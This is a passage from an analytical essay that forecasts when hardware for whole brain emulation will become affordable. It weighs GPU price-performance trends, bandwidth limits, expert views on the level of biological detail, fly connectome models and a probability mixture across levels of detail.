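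The 4.2-year column is too optimistic for a fixed budget. The threefold growth comes from *AI and Memory Wall* (2024), which tracked the peak speed of server hardware over 20 years, regardless of price. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the release prices of NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs rose by 14.8 percent a year while their 32-bit speed rose by 51.4 percent. Speed therefore took about 5.5 years to grow tenfold, but speed per dollar took 8.5.

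Other researchers have found similar growth in speed per dollar with different samples. Del Sozzo and colleagues quote a rate of 30 percent a year from the research group Epoch AI, which covered many more kinds of chip. They also quote an estimate by Baily and colleagues that the price of a given speed fell by about 24 percent a year, which means 32 percent more speed per dollar. Growth was faster for 16-bit arithmetic, at 40.8 percent a year or 6.7 years per order of magnitude, so the 6.4-year column is reasonable for a simulation that can use shorter numbers efficiently. All these figures depend on uncertain prices. NVIDIA usually doesn't publish prices for its best chips, large customers negotiate their own, and Del Sozzo and colleagues had to leave about a third of the GPUs out of their per-dollar analysis.

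Even 8.5 years may be too fast for brain simulation. Del Sozzo and colleagues use tensor-core speeds once they become available, which was in 2020 for 32-bit arithmetic. General-purpose cores have improved much less since then. NVIDIA lists the H100, released in 2022, at 67 trillion FLOP/s on these cores, so Rubin is less than twice as fast after four years and several price rises. Two chips don't establish a trend, but they show that chip designers have recently put most of their effort into tensor-core arithmetic, which emulations may not be able to use.

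With a larger budget of $1 billion, a project could buy 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s of Rubin chips, or about 10^18 FLOP/s in complete racks. Either is already enough for the spiking level. If the project pays only for chips, the hardware for the five-compartment model becomes affordable between 2029 and 2033. The range for the roadmap's compartmental figure is 2041 to 2057.

Some AI companies and governments already spend on this scale. NVIDIA is working on a Japanese data centre with 27,500 Rubin GPUs. Together, their general-purpose cores would provide 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP/s, more than three times the roadmap's processing figure for a spiking emulation. The GPUs would also have about 7,900 terabytes of fast memory, just under the roadmap's figure of 8,000. An emulation on this hardware could still run slower than real time. A hundredfold gap between capacity and counted operations, as in the 2021 cerebellum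 simulation, would delay an emulation date by 13 years at the commodity rate.

### How the 2008 dates have fared

The roadmap forecast that a $100 million supercomputer would deliver 10^18 FLOP/s in 2019, but none did. El Capitan, an American supercomputer from 2024, reaches 1.74 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Zanichelli and colleagues put the typical cost of a supercomputer in this class at $600 million, which gives 2.9 billion FLOP/s per dollar. The roadmap's supercomputer formula predicts about 217 billion for 2024, about 75 times as many.

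Roadrunner and El Capitan also give a rough measure of the true rate at which speed per dollar has grown. It rose by a factor of about 280 in the 16 years between them, or one order of magnitude every 6.5 years, before adjusting for inflation. So supercomputers seem to have become cheaper at about the rate Sandberg and Bostrom expected for commodity computers. The faster rate came from a period when the machines were also getting bigger.

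The commodity forecast has been fairly accurate. It predicted that $1 million would buy 2.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s in 2026, and that sum actually buys 2.4 × 10^15 FLOP/s in Rubin chips or 10^15 in complete racks. The 6.4-year column in the 2026 table therefore nearly repeats the roadmap's dates of 2042, 2068 and 2087.

Some of that agreement is luck. The formula describes ordinary computers and counts in 2007 dollars, while the Rubin figure is the theoretical peak of a specialised chip in 2026 dollars. The result would also have been very different if Sandberg and Bostrom had started from graphics cards. In a footnote, they mention a disputed claim that consumer cards cost only about $0.20 per billion FLOP/s in 2008, less than half of what Rubin costs in 2026. At that price and the same 6.4-year rate, $1 million would have bought a spiking emulation in 2022. Agreement with one forecast is therefore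 modest evidence for the forecast's rate, and weaker evidence that the rate will hold until the 2080s.

The roadmap's memory dates were too optimistic. It projected that memory per dollar would grow tenfold every 4.8 years and that $1 million would buy the spiking level's 8,000 terabytes in 2019. In mid-2026, the fast memory used in Rubin GPUs cost about $16.60 per gigabyte by Bernstein's estimate, so 8,000 terabytes would cost about $133 million. Slower kinds of memory can be cheaper, and a shortage has pushed up memory prices. Even so, seven years after the predicted date, $1 million is about two orders of magnitude short.

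### When moving data is the limit

The hardware date is later if data movement limits the simulation, because bandwidth has improved more slowly than arithmetic. Zanichelli and colleagues give two-year growth factors of 3.0 for computing speed, 1.6 for memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip reads its memory) and 1.4 for interconnect bandwidth (the rate at which chips exchange data). At these rates, a tenfold improvement takes 4.2, 9.8 and 13.7 years respectively. If data traffic grew in step with arithmetic, the seven orders of magnitude between the spiking and metabolome levels would take 69 years at the memory rate and 96 at the interconnect rate, compared with 29 for computing. But traffic probably grows less than that. If a program reads everything it has stored once per time step, the roadmap's storage figures imply only 3.1 orders of magnitude more traffic at the metabolome level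 than at the spiking level. The gap between the two levels would then be 30 years at the memory rate or 42 at the interconnect rate.

Bandwidth has a bigger effect on the starting point. A Rubin GPU reads 19.2 terabytes per second, so $1 million buys about 3.5 × 10^14 bytes per second. A spiking emulation that read its 8,000 terabytes a thousand times a second would need 8 × 10^18 bytes per second, which is 4.4 orders of magnitude more. At 9.8 years per order, $1 million would buy enough bandwidth in 2069. It would buy enough arithmetic in 2037, at the corresponding rate of 4.2 years per order.

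Event-driven software could remove most of this delay. At one spike per neuron per second, it would cut the required computation by three orders of magnitude and bring the date back to 2039, though real machines would achieve only part of that reduction.

The bandwidth rates also ignore prices. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory bandwidth per dollar of GPU grew by only 7.8 percent a year, or about 31 years per order of magnitude. At that rate, even the event-driven spiking emulation would not arrive until about 2068. That date is probably too pessimistic, because the rate is based on the price of a whole GPU, and much of that price now pays for tensor cores that a brain simulation would barely use. A chip with less arithmetic hardware and more memory bandwidth might offer much more bandwidth per dollar, if enough customers wanted one.

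## How probable each level of detail is

The hardware dates differ by decades depending on the level of detail, so a forecaster has to estimate how likely an emulation is to need each level. Nobody has emulated a brain at any level, so there are no past cases to count. The probabilities have to come from expert judgement and from experiments on what simplified brain models can reproduce.

### What experts have said

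Sandberg and Bostrom report an informal poll of participants at the 2007 Oxford workshop. The consensus appeared to be that emulation needs a model between level 4 and level 6. Two participants thought a coarser model might do, and two others suggested that some elements might have to be at level 8 or 9, at least at first. Fiala, who drew up the original list of levels, thought that fully capturing the contributions of ion channels, signalling chemicals and random synaptic transmission would probably take level 6 or finer.

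The roadmap doesn't report how many people voted, but it acknowledges 13 participants by name. If all 13 voted, each pair of dissenters made up about 15 percent of the group. Those shares are not probabilities, because each person gave only a best guess, and somebody who chose level 5 might still have thought level 7 quite likely. People who think whole brain emulation is hopeless would also have been less likely to attend a two-day discussion of it. Some of the participants, such as the economist Robin Hanson and the philosopher Toby Ord, were not neuroscientists.

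So the poll supports a central range of levels 4 to 6, with some probability on both sides. The roadmap's computing figures for levels 4 and 6 differ by seven orders of magnitude, so even a forecaster who fully accepts the consensus still has decades of uncertainty about the date.

In *What are memories made of?*, a formal survey of neuroscientists, most respondents agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths, rather than in molecular or subcellular details. This favours the spiking and compartmental levels. But respondents did not agree on which physical scale is critical, and the only features a majority considered too small to matter were the atomic details of biological molecules and anything smaller. The median respondent gave a 40 percent chance that memories could be extracted from a preserved brain, but opinions varied widely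 and may have fallen into two camps, in which case few respondents held a view close to the median. Respondents gave even odds that emulation from a preserved brain would be possible for a worm by 2045, a mouse by 2065 and a human by 2125.

Knowing where the brain stores memories also doesn't tell us how much detail a running model needs. Synaptic strengths could hold everything a person remembers, while the rules that change those strengths depend on proteins. The model would then have to account for proteins even though the scan need not record them.

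More recent opinions appear in the Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), which summarises talks given to about thirty researchers. Michael Andregg, of the computing company Fathom Radiant, argued that providing enough computing may be easier than people assume, especially if a circuit-level simulation is sufficient. He also said that most estimates leave out communication between processors. Networking equipment then cost about $10 per gigabit per second. His optimism depends partly on a coarse level of detail being enough, so it isn't independent evidence for that view.

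Two other speakers thought that emulation plans leave out important parts of the brain. Renaud Jolivet said that glia make up 80 percent of the cells in the cortex and that good computational models of them don't exist. Barry Bentley said that neurons also exchange chemical signals outside synapses. He reported that in the worm *C. elegans*, synapses connect only about 1 percent of the pairs of neurons whose activity is correlated. This figure alone is weak evidence for such signals, because correlations can also arise through intermediate neurons or shared inputs. But Bentley added that most of the worm's receptors for signalling chemicals are on cells that have no synapse from the cells that release those chemicals.

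These objections don't fit neatly into the list of levels. A modeller could add glia or diffuse chemical signals to a spiking model without simulating individual proteins, and this might take little computing. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020) cites a study of zebrafish in which glial cells kept track of failed actions and then changed the fish's behaviour, so glia can matter a great deal. But many glial signals take seconds, and neuropeptides, a large class of signalling molecules, are released rarely and act on whole groups of cells. A neuron may have to fire about 400 times to release a single packet of them. A program could update such slow and imprecise signals far less often than it updates synapses.

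A hardware forecast therefore needs probabilities for the number of FLOP/s, and the level of detail is only a rough guide to that number.

### Carlsmith's distribution

Carlsmith gives such probabilities, but he produced them for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that wanted to know when AI might match human abilities. After consulting more than 30 experts, he concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is probably enough for a computer to match what the brain can do, given the right software. He put the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is required at under 10 percent.

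In an appendix, he gives a fuller distribution for one type of model, which has a unit for every neuron and a connection for every synapse, each with roughly the same role in performing tasks as its biological counterpart. The last column below shows which emulation estimates fall in each range.

| FLOP/s needed | Carlsmith's probability | Emulation estimates in this range |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^13 | 15% | None |
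| 10^13 to 10^15 | 30% | Roadmap's population level (10^15), at the upper edge |
| 10^15 to 10^17 | 30% | Spiking model with event-driven software (2 × 10^16) |
| 10^17 to 10^21 | 20% | Roadmap's spiking level (10^18); five compartments per neuron (1.4 × 10^19) |
| Above 10^21 | 5% | Roadmap's compartmental level (10^22) and all the molecular levels |

Carlsmith calls these rough subjective probabilities and warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low numbers. His median is around 10^15 FLOP/s. Using it in place of the roadmap's figures would lower the computing requirement by three orders of magnitude at the spiking level, seven at the compartmental level and ten at the metabolome level. Since $1 million already buys about 10^15 FLOP/s, a forecaster who used his median would give that sum about an even chance of buying enough hardware for an emulation today.

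The two estimates for the spiking level differ partly because they count different things. Carlsmith counts operations each time a spike reaches a synapse, which he assumes happens 10^13 to 10^15 times a second across the whole brain. The roadmap's model updates 10^15 connections a thousand times a second, or 10^18 updates a second. An emulation could avoid many of these updates by using event-driven software.

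The more important difference is that Carlsmith's model only has to perform tasks as well as a person, while an emulation has to reproduce the brain's causal dynamics. His model's neurons can be simplified internally in any way that doesn't hurt performance. The model also doesn't have to match a particular person, and he treats all normal adult brains as equivalent. He makes a similar point about the V100, an older NVIDIA GPU that performs about 10^14 FLOP/s. Simulating the chip transistor by transistor would take far more than 10^14 FLOP/s, but the simulated chip would do no more useful work than the real one.

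The retina gives a rough idea of how large this difference could be. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that matching its ability to detect edges and motion takes about 10^9 calculations per second. Carlsmith also looked at neural networks that other researchers had trained to predict the firing of retinal cells. Scaled up to a whole retina, these need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, or 10,000 to 100,000 times as much. The networks may be larger than necessary, and Moravec left out some of what the retina does. Even so, reproducing the firing of individual cells plausibly takes much more computing than performing the task they carry out together.

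Carlsmith gives a 5 percent probability to requirements above 10^21 FLOP/s, and this is the part of his distribution that applies least to emulation. It rests largely on an argument about energy. The brain can use at most about 2 × 10^20 molecules per second of ATP, the chemical that powers its cells. If each useful operation uses at least one molecule, and one FLOP can replace each operation, then about 10^20 FLOP/s should be enough. This limits how much useful computation the brain can do, but not how much arithmetic it takes to simulate the brain's parts. Carlsmith points out that a process that uses very little energy can take a great many FLOP/s to model. His 5 percent therefore can't be used to estimate the probability that emulation needs molecular detail.

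His distribution is more relevant to someone who would count an emulation as successful if it could do a human job. This standard is close to the roadmap's criterion of fitness for a social role, and it doesn't require the emulation to match any individual's inner workings.

### Simple models of the fly and worm

The best evidence for coarse models comes from the fruit fly. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes a 2024 model that Shiu and colleagues built from a wiring map of an adult fly's brain. It has 127,400 integrate-and-fire neurons, all with the same electrical properties. The strength of each connection depends on how many synapses it contains, and the researchers adjusted only one number, the strength per synapse. They tested 164 of the model's predictions, mainly about which neurons drive feeding and grooming, and 91 percent agreed with experiments.

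That is a remarkable result for a model with no gap junctions (channels through which electric current passes directly from one cell to another), neuromodulation, learning or spontaneous activity. But a model can correctly predict which neurons trigger a behaviour even if it gets the timing of their spikes wrong, and an emulation has to pass harder tests than that.

*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) applied the same settings to a map of another fly. This map includes the nerve cord, which controls the legs, and the model has 172,433 neurons. The researchers chose 15 pathways with known roles in behaviour and set the criteria for each test in advance. Seven passed. A pathway generally worked if it supplied at least 2 percent of the synapses onto its target.

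Some of those passes are weaker than they look. Two were for steering neurons, which passed if they produced more activity in the legs on their own side. In the simulated body, that extra activity turns the fly away from that side, while these neurons turn a real fly towards it. At least one of them normally steers by shortening the strides on its own side, but the model's leg neurons were silent, so there was no activity to reduce. With a little random input to every neuron, the expected reduction appeared but fell just short of the threshold. The same input made the response to sugar, another of the seven, too weak to pass.

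The model's failures can be informative too. A neuron called the giant fibre triggers the fly's escape jump, but in the model it couldn't make the relevant motor neuron fire. In a real fly, gap junctions also connect the two cells, but the wiring map doesn't show them. The pathway worked once the researchers added a connection by hand to represent these junctions. The model also responded too strongly to smells. An odour activated about 68 percent of its Kenyon cells, which take part in learning about odours, compared with 5 to 10 percent in a real fly. The researchers fixed this by reducing one class of synapse to 15 percent of its original strength. Before that change, the simulated fly learned to avoid an odour even when it had been absent during training.

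With a simulated body, the model reached 95 percent of 32 odour sources, while a network with the same number of connections per neuron but shuffled partners reached 18 percent. The real wiring clearly contributes something, but a hand-written rule set the turning direction from the difference in smell between left and right, and the network mostly determined whether to approach or avoid. *The cyborg fly* (2026) reports a similar division in another model, where reflexes worked but coordination needed stand-in controllers.

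These problems come more from missing data than from the level of detail. A spiking model can include gap junctions, background activity and better synaptic strengths without representing a single ion channel. It would need more computing, because current can flow through gap junctions all the time, so event-driven software can't skip the time between spikes. Minnick and colleagues tested only spiking neurons, so their results can't show whether compartments would have helped. The fly work is moderate evidence that level 4 is enough for reflexes and simple choices, and weak evidence about anything more complex.

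Researchers have built more detailed models of *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. One of them, BAAIWorm, connects neurons with many compartments to a simulated body. But signals measured in the living worm don't spread as expected from its anatomy. If Bentley is right that many of these signals travel outside synapses, adding more compartments to each neuron won't correct the mismatch.

The best test would be to model the same animal at several levels of detail and compare each version with recordings of its neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues propose a similar "detail-first" strategy for worms, larval zebrafish and flies. Researchers would collect structural, functional and molecular data from the same individuals to find out which details a faithful model needs. Recordings are not yet good enough for this, since by 2025 no method could record individual spikes from more than 90 percent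 of the neurons in any animal at once. Larval zebrafish come closest, with nearly complete recordings of calcium levels, a slower and less direct sign of firing. In mice, calcium recordings cover about a million neurons in the cortex.

### How much happens inside a neuron

Experiments on single neurons compare different levels of detail. *BrainFuse* (2026) reports training two networks with the same architecture to imitate a large neuron from the cortex, one using integrate-and-fire units and the other using the more detailed Hodgkin–Huxley equations. The Hodgkin–Huxley version reproduced more of the neuron's spikes, tended to get their timing right and followed its voltage more closely.

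The imitated neuron was itself a detailed computer model, so the result shows that simple units lose some of what is in a compartmental model, but not that the brain depends on what they lose. The comparison also doesn't account for Hodgkin–Huxley units needing much more computing. A more useful comparison for a hardware forecast would give the simple units the same amount of computing, perhaps by using many of them for each neuron.

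A 2020 study by Beniaguev and colleagues, which Carlsmith discusses, suggests that a lot of computing might be necessary. They trained artificial neural networks to reproduce the output of a detailed model of one cortical neuron and needed a very large network to do it well. Using one such network for each of 10^11 neurons would take about 10^21 FLOP/s, which is a thousand times the roadmap's figure for the spiking level and a tenth of its figure for the compartmental level.

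Carlsmith gives this result little weight, partly because the network had to predict voltages and individual spikes very precisely, which may be unnecessary for performing tasks. That precision could matter more for an emulation, so a forecaster of emulation dates should probably give the result more weight than he does. The result is still an upper estimate, since a smaller network or a simplified set of equations might predict them as accurately.

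Sandberg and Bostrom cite a 2006 review which concluded that models with a few compartments can carry out most of the computations known to be biologically relevant, except possibly those involving complicated interactions between signals in the dendrites. If that is right, much of the probability for the compartmental level belongs near 10^19 FLOP/s, the figure for five compartments per neuron, rather than near 10^22.

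*How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) goes further and argues that the brain's algorithms, even at the level of single neurons, may depend on relatively few biological details. It cites successful models of neurons that contain little biology, but says the approach probably won't work everywhere. The goal is to explain why neurons respond to the world as they do. A theory could do that for people in general and still be unable to predict how one person's neurons respond, which an emulation of that person has to do.

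### Learning over hours and days

Most of this evidence concerns how neurons behave over short periods. The case for molecular detail is stronger for lasting changes, because simple learning rules leave out the chemistry through which sleep, stress and drugs affect learning. An emulation with these rules might seem normal at first, but over several weeks its memory, emotions and personality could drift from the original person's.

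A wrong rule would also be hard to detect in advance. Imaging methods that show the fine structure of synapses across a brain destroy the tissue, so they can't show how the same synapses change over several days.

But a model doesn't necessarily have to simulate the molecules that a process depends on. It might use one number for tiredness or the dose of a drug, and another for how much that slows learning. Existing models of synaptic learning range from rules that store only the synapse's current strength to simulations of more than 30 substances. Sandberg and Bostrom think it very likely that the simplest rules are inadequate and that a handful of variables per synapse would cover most of what experimenters have observed.

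Carlsmith also counts learning among the largest uncertainties in his estimates. His best guess is that learning takes between 1 and 100 operations each time a spike reaches a synapse, which would keep the total at or below about 10^17 FLOP/s. Some of the experts he spoke to were open to much higher numbers. He argues that not knowing how the brain learns is a reason to keep high estimates in the distribution, but not to treat them as the best guess.

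Even if an emulation has to model proteins, it may not need the roadmap's 10^26 FLOP/s for that level. The roadmap assumes that a program updates 10^19 concentrations 10,000 times a second, with 1,000 operations per update. Updating them once a second would take 10^22 FLOP/s, the same as the roadmap's compartmental level. One update a second would be too slow for calcium but probably fast enough for many of the processes behind lasting memory.

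The probabilities should therefore depend on how long the emulation has to work. If an hour is enough, most of the probability should go to the spiking and compartmental levels. If the emulation has to live and learn for years, a substantial share should go to levels 6 and 7. The evidence isn't good enough to estimate that share precisely, and reasonable forecasters could choose 20 percent or 50 percent.

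### Unequal steps between levels

The numbering of the levels can mislead a forecaster who assigns these probabilities, because the increase in required computing from one level to the next varies widely.

| Step | Increase in the roadmap's computing figure |
|---|---|
| Population to spiking (3 to 4) | 3 orders of magnitude |
| Spiking to compartmental (4 to 5) | 4 |
| Compartmental to metabolome (5 to 6) | 3 |
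| Metabolome to proteome (6 to 7) | 1 |
| Proteome to protein complexes (7 to 8) | 1 |
| Protein complexes to their distribution (8 to 9) | 3 |
| Distribution of complexes to single molecules (9 to 10) | 13 |

A forecaster who claims to have no idea which level is right might give the seven levels from 4 to 10 equal probabilities. Five of them are molecular, so the molecular levels get 71 percent of the probability, and the median requirement is 10^26 FLOP/s. These results depend largely on how the list divides up the chemistry. If the list had combined levels 6, 7 and 8, whose requirements span only two orders of magnitude, equal probabilities would have given the molecular levels 60 percent.

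Spreading the probability evenly over orders of magnitude between 10^18 and 10^43 FLOP/s puts the median at about 3 × 10^30. It also puts more than half of the probability between levels 9 and 10, where the roadmap has no candidate model. A forecaster who chooses this neutral-looking distribution is still making a judgement about biology.

Averages can also mislead. If an expert gives level 5 a 90 percent chance and level 10 a 10 percent chance, the average level is 5.5, which suggests a requirement only slightly above the compartmental one. But the average exponent is 24.1, about two orders of magnitude above the compartmental level's 22, because level 10's exponent is so high. The median is still 10^22. Medians and other percentiles are safer summaries here because they don't depend on how extreme the most demanding level is.

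The safest approach is to estimate a range of FLOP/s for each level and then give each level a probability. The ranges can overlap, because an inefficient spiking model may need as much computing as an efficient compartmental one, and a model with slowly updated proteins may need no more than the roadmap's compartmental model. The same approach applies to simulations that pick a level at random, as Sandberg's 2014 model does.

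Some probability also belongs outside the list of levels. *Biostasis* describes the view that an emulation must have the same physical interactions between its parts as a brain, which might require neuromorphic hardware (chips whose circuits imitate neurons). Adding this view's probability to level 10 or 11 would be a mistake, because conventional computers would never meet its requirement, however fast they became.

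### The first emulation and later ones

Experts who name different levels may be answering different questions, some about the first emulation and others about later ones. The two workshop participants who suggested levels 8 and 9 thought those details might be necessary at first, but mature emulations could run mostly at levels 4 and 5 once people understood the basics. They might therefore have agreed with the majority about how much detail a brain emulation ultimately needs. On the roadmap's figures, a first emulation at level 8 would take five orders of magnitude more computing than a later one at level 5, and nine more than one at level 4.

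The date of the first emulation depends on the level of detail its builders actually use. They may include extra detail to be safe, but a finer model is only safer if they can supply the right parameter values. As Sandberg and Bostrom point out, detailed models often have many free parameters, and the builders would have to guess any protein concentration they couldn't measure. A simpler model fitted to good recordings could be more accurate.

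Work on small animals could show which details an emulation can leave out before anyone tries to emulate a human. The fly map that Minnick and colleagues used has about 36 million synapses. If computing needs rise in proportion to synapses, as Sandberg and Bostrom assume, a metabolome-level model of that fly would take about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s. That is less than the roadmap's figure for a spiking model of a human, and the largest supercomputers can already provide it. But researchers lack the molecular data to build such a model, and what they learned from it might not apply to people. For example, much of the evidence for computation in dendrites comes from the large pyramidal cells of the mammalian cortex, which flies lack.

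Getting enough computing power to include every detail would take a long time. In the roadmap's commodity forecast, $1 million buys enough computing power for level 4 in 2042 and for level 8 in 2100. Neuroscientists would have the 58 years in between to find out which details matter. If they succeeded, the first emulation could use a coarser model, and its date would depend on when they made that discovery rather than on when level 8 became affordable.

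## Combining weighted levels into one distribution

Sandberg and Bostrom gave each level of detail its own hardware date and did not combine the dates into one forecast. A forecaster who has a probability for each level can do so with a weighted mixture:

P(T ≤ t) = Σ wᵢ × P(T ≤ t | level i)

T is the hardware date. The weight wᵢ is the probability that the first emulation runs at level i, and the weights add up to 1. The last term is the probability that the hardware is affordable by year t if the emulation runs at that level. The forecaster works out a date distribution for each level, multiplies each by its weight, and adds the results.

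The levels can have different distributions. For example, a forecaster who thinks memory will limit a spiking model can use a slower hardware trend for that level than for the others.

### A worked example

As an illustration, suppose the weights are 25 percent for the spiking level, 50 percent for the compartmental level and 25 percent for the metabolome level. These weights match the range that most of the Oxford workshop's participants favoured, but the evidence doesn't support exact figures. The computing requirements, taken from the roadmap, are 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25 FLOP/s respectively.

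Suppose also that the budget is $1 million and that two hardware trends are equally likely, one taking 4.2 years per order of magnitude and the other 6.4. Three levels and two trends make six possible outcomes, and the earlier calculation from 2026 prices gives a date for each.

| Hardware date | Level | Years per order of magnitude | Probability | Cumulative probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2037 | Spiking | 4.2 | 12.5% | 12.5% |
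| 2043 | Spiking | 6.4 | 12.5% | 25% |
| 2054 | Compartmental | 4.2 | 25% | 50% |
| 2066 | Metabolome | 4.2 | 12.5% | 62.5% |
| 2068 | Compartmental | 6.4 | 25% | 87.5% |
| 2088 | Metabolome | 6.4 | 12.5% | 100% |

The formula gives the same cumulative figures. By 2060, a spiking emulation is affordable under both trends, a compartmental one under one trend, and a metabolome-level one under neither. The cumulative probability for 2060 is therefore 0.25 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.5.

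The cumulative probability reaches exactly 50 percent in 2054 and stays there until 2066, so any year in between could serve as the median. Moving one percentage point of weight from the compartmental to the metabolome level would put the median at 2066. The median is this sensitive to the weights because there are only six outcomes, which is a good reason not to rely on it too heavily. The 90th percentile is 2088.

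These dates are probably too early, because the 4.2-year trend is based on hardware speeds without accounting for prices. With the 8.5-year trend, the median falls between 2068 and 2082 and the 90th percentile is 2108.

On the other hand, the example uses the roadmap's demanding figure for every compartmental model. A forecaster could instead give half of that level's weight to models with five compartments per neuron, which need 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s and have hardware dates of 2042 and 2050. The original two trends then give eight equally likely outcomes, with a median between 2050 and 2054. The median is earlier, even though the weights on the levels are unchanged, because the forecaster has used a range of requirements within one level.

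### How much of the spread comes from the level

Variance is a convenient way to compare the sources of uncertainty. It is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root, the standard deviation, is in years. The variance of a mixture splits exactly into two parts:

Var(T) = Var(E[T | level]) + E[Var(T | level)]

The first part measures how far apart the levels' average dates are, and the second measures how uncertain the date remains once we know the level. In the example, the average dates are 2040 for the spiking level, 2061 for the compartmental level and 2077 for the metabolome level. The overall average is about 2060.

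- Between levels: 0.25 × 19.75² + 0.5 × 1.25² + 0.25 × 17.25² = 173
- Within levels: 0.25 × 3² + 0.5 × 7² + 0.25 × 11² = 57

The total variance is 230, so the standard deviation is about 15 years. The level of detail accounts for 75 percent of the variance, and the hardware trend by itself accounts for 21 percent. The remaining 4 percent comes from the interaction between the two, since a slow trend delays a demanding model by more years than it delays a simple one.

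With the 6.4-year and 8.5-year trends, the level's share rises to 87 percent, because the same seven orders of magnitude between the spiking and metabolome levels take longer to cross while the gap between the two trends hardly changes.

The example has so far assumed a budget of $1 million, but nobody knows how much the first project will spend. Suppose the budget could be anywhere from $1 million to $1 billion, with its logarithm spread evenly over that range. A budget between $1 million and $10 million is then as likely as one between $100 million and $1 billion.

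This makes the mean date eight years earlier, about 2052, but raises the total variance only from 230 to 231, because a larger budget also leaves fewer orders of magnitude to gain and so less time for the two trends to diverge. The budget accounts for about 10 percent of the variance, the level for 75 percent and the trend for the rest.

The budget matters much less than the level because it varies over a smaller range. The budget's standard deviation is 0.87 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for the computing requirement. To contribute as much variance as the level, the budget would have to span 8.6 orders of magnitude, from $1 million to about $400 trillion, several times the world's annual economic output.

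### Humps and misleading averages

A graph of the example's probabilities has six separate spikes. Accounting for the uncertainty in requirements, prices and trends would smooth them, but the result could still have several humps. Two bell curves with equal weights and equal standard deviations merge into a single hump only if their centres are no more than two standard deviations apart. Levels whose requirements differ by several orders of magnitude can easily have centres further apart than that.

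Spreading the budget evenly removes the spikes but leaves a dip. The chance that the hardware first becomes affordable in a given year is about 1.6 percent until 2037, when even a $1 million project could run a spiking model if the trend is fast. The chance then drops to about 0.7 percent a year until 2041, and exceeds 3 percent around 2050, as compartmental models become affordable. The compartmental and metabolome levels overlap more, since a metabolome model on the fast trend becomes affordable two years before a compartmental model on the slow one.

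The dip between humps in the example forecast means that few combinations of level and trend give a date in those years. It does not mean that progress will stop and start, because computing gets cheaper at a steady rate under either trend.

The mean can also fall in a year that isn't the predicted date under any of the assumptions. With a $1 million budget, the mean is about 2060, which is in the middle of a twelve-year gap between predicted dates.

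Averaging the computing requirements before converting them to a date hides even more of the uncertainty. The weighted average of the exponents 18, 22 and 25 is 21.75. A requirement of 10^21.75 FLOP/s gives 2053 on the fast trend and 2067 on the slow one, so the range shrinks from 51 years to 14. This method leaves out the uncertainty about biology, which caused three quarters of the variance.

Averaging the FLOP/s figures instead of their exponents is worse. The result is about 2.5 × 10^24, and 99.8 percent of it comes from the metabolome level, which has only a quarter of the weight. This method gives 2064 and 2084. The average of those two dates is 14 years later than the mixture's mean, even though the biological assumptions are the same. Forecasters should convert each level's requirement to a date before combining the levels.

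### What an experiment would change

A mixture also lets a forecaster express the value of an experiment in years. Suppose researchers showed convincingly that an emulation doesn't need the metabolome level. The forecaster would remove that level's 25 percent weight and scale up the others in proportion, to one third for the spiking level and two thirds for the compartmental level.

Weaker evidence might instead favor the metabolome level and double its weight from 25 to 50 percent. By Bayes' rule, this requires a result that is three times as likely if the emulation requires metabolites as if it doesn't, because the odds rise from 1:3 to 1:1. The other two levels' weights then fall to about 17 and 33 percent.

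| Result of the experiment | Median, $1 million | 90th percentile, $1 million | Median, $1 million to $1 billion | 90th percentile, $1 million to $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No experiment | 2054 to 2066 | 2088 | 2052 | 2073 |
| Metabolome level excluded | 2054 | 2068 | 2048 | 2062 |
| Metabolome weight doubled | 2066 | 2088 | 2058 | 2080 |

Excluding the metabolome level mainly affects the late dates. With a $1 million budget, the 90th percentile moves 20 years earlier, while the median settles at the early end of its range. Doubling the level's weight leaves the 90th percentile at 2088 because that was already the latest possible date. The columns with an uncertain budget better show what to expect from a realistic forecast, in which the percentiles move gradually.

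An experiment can widen the forecast. A result that doubles the metabolome weight raises the standard deviation from 15.2 to 16.1 years, because it moves probability away from the middle level. A forecaster can still calculate beforehand how much an experiment should narrow the forecast on average. An experiment that would settle whether the metabolome level is needed has a 75 percent chance of excluding the level and a 25 percent chance of confirming it. Averaged over both results, the variance falls from 230 to about 130, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 11.4 years.

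For comparison, learning which of the two hardware trends is right would reduce the standard deviation to 13.4 years, and learning the exact level would reduce it to 7.5. Under these assumptions, a decisive answer about metabolites would narrow the forecast more than knowing the hardware trend. But this depends on the weights. If the metabolome level had started at 5 percent, ruling it out would have changed the forecast little.

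### If no level is enough

All the calculations so far assume that one of the three levels will work. A forecaster might also give some weight to the possibility that no feasible amount of detail is enough, perhaps because the brain has no usable scale separation or because some of what it does isn't computable. The date for this possibility is "never", so its term in the formula is zero for every year.

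Suppose it gets 20 percent, and the other weights shrink to 20, 40 and 20 percent. Every cumulative probability in the worked example is then multiplied by 0.8:

| By the end of | If one of the levels works | With 20 percent on "never" |
|---|---|---|
| 2037 | 12.5% | 10% |
| 2043 | 25% | 20% |
| 2054 | 50% | 40% |
| 2066 | 62.5% | 50% |
| 2068 | 87.5% | 70% |
| 2088 | 100% | 80% |

The curve levels off at 80 percent, so there is no 90th percentile. The median is now 2066, but there would be no median if "never" had more than half the weight. If "never" has any positive weight, the mean doesn't exist, because one of the values being averaged is infinite.

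The original median of 2054 to 2066 now assumes that emulation happens eventually, as do the dates from Sandberg's 2014 model. A forecaster who quotes it should also state the 20 percent chance of "never".

### Cotra's biological anchors

The best-known forecast of this kind was about AI. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Ajeya Cotra (2020), then at Open Philanthropy, estimated when developers could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI with an impact at least as profound as the Industrial Revolution's. She didn't know how much computation the training would take, so she weighted six hypotheses, most of them based on a biological quantity. She drew on Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power.

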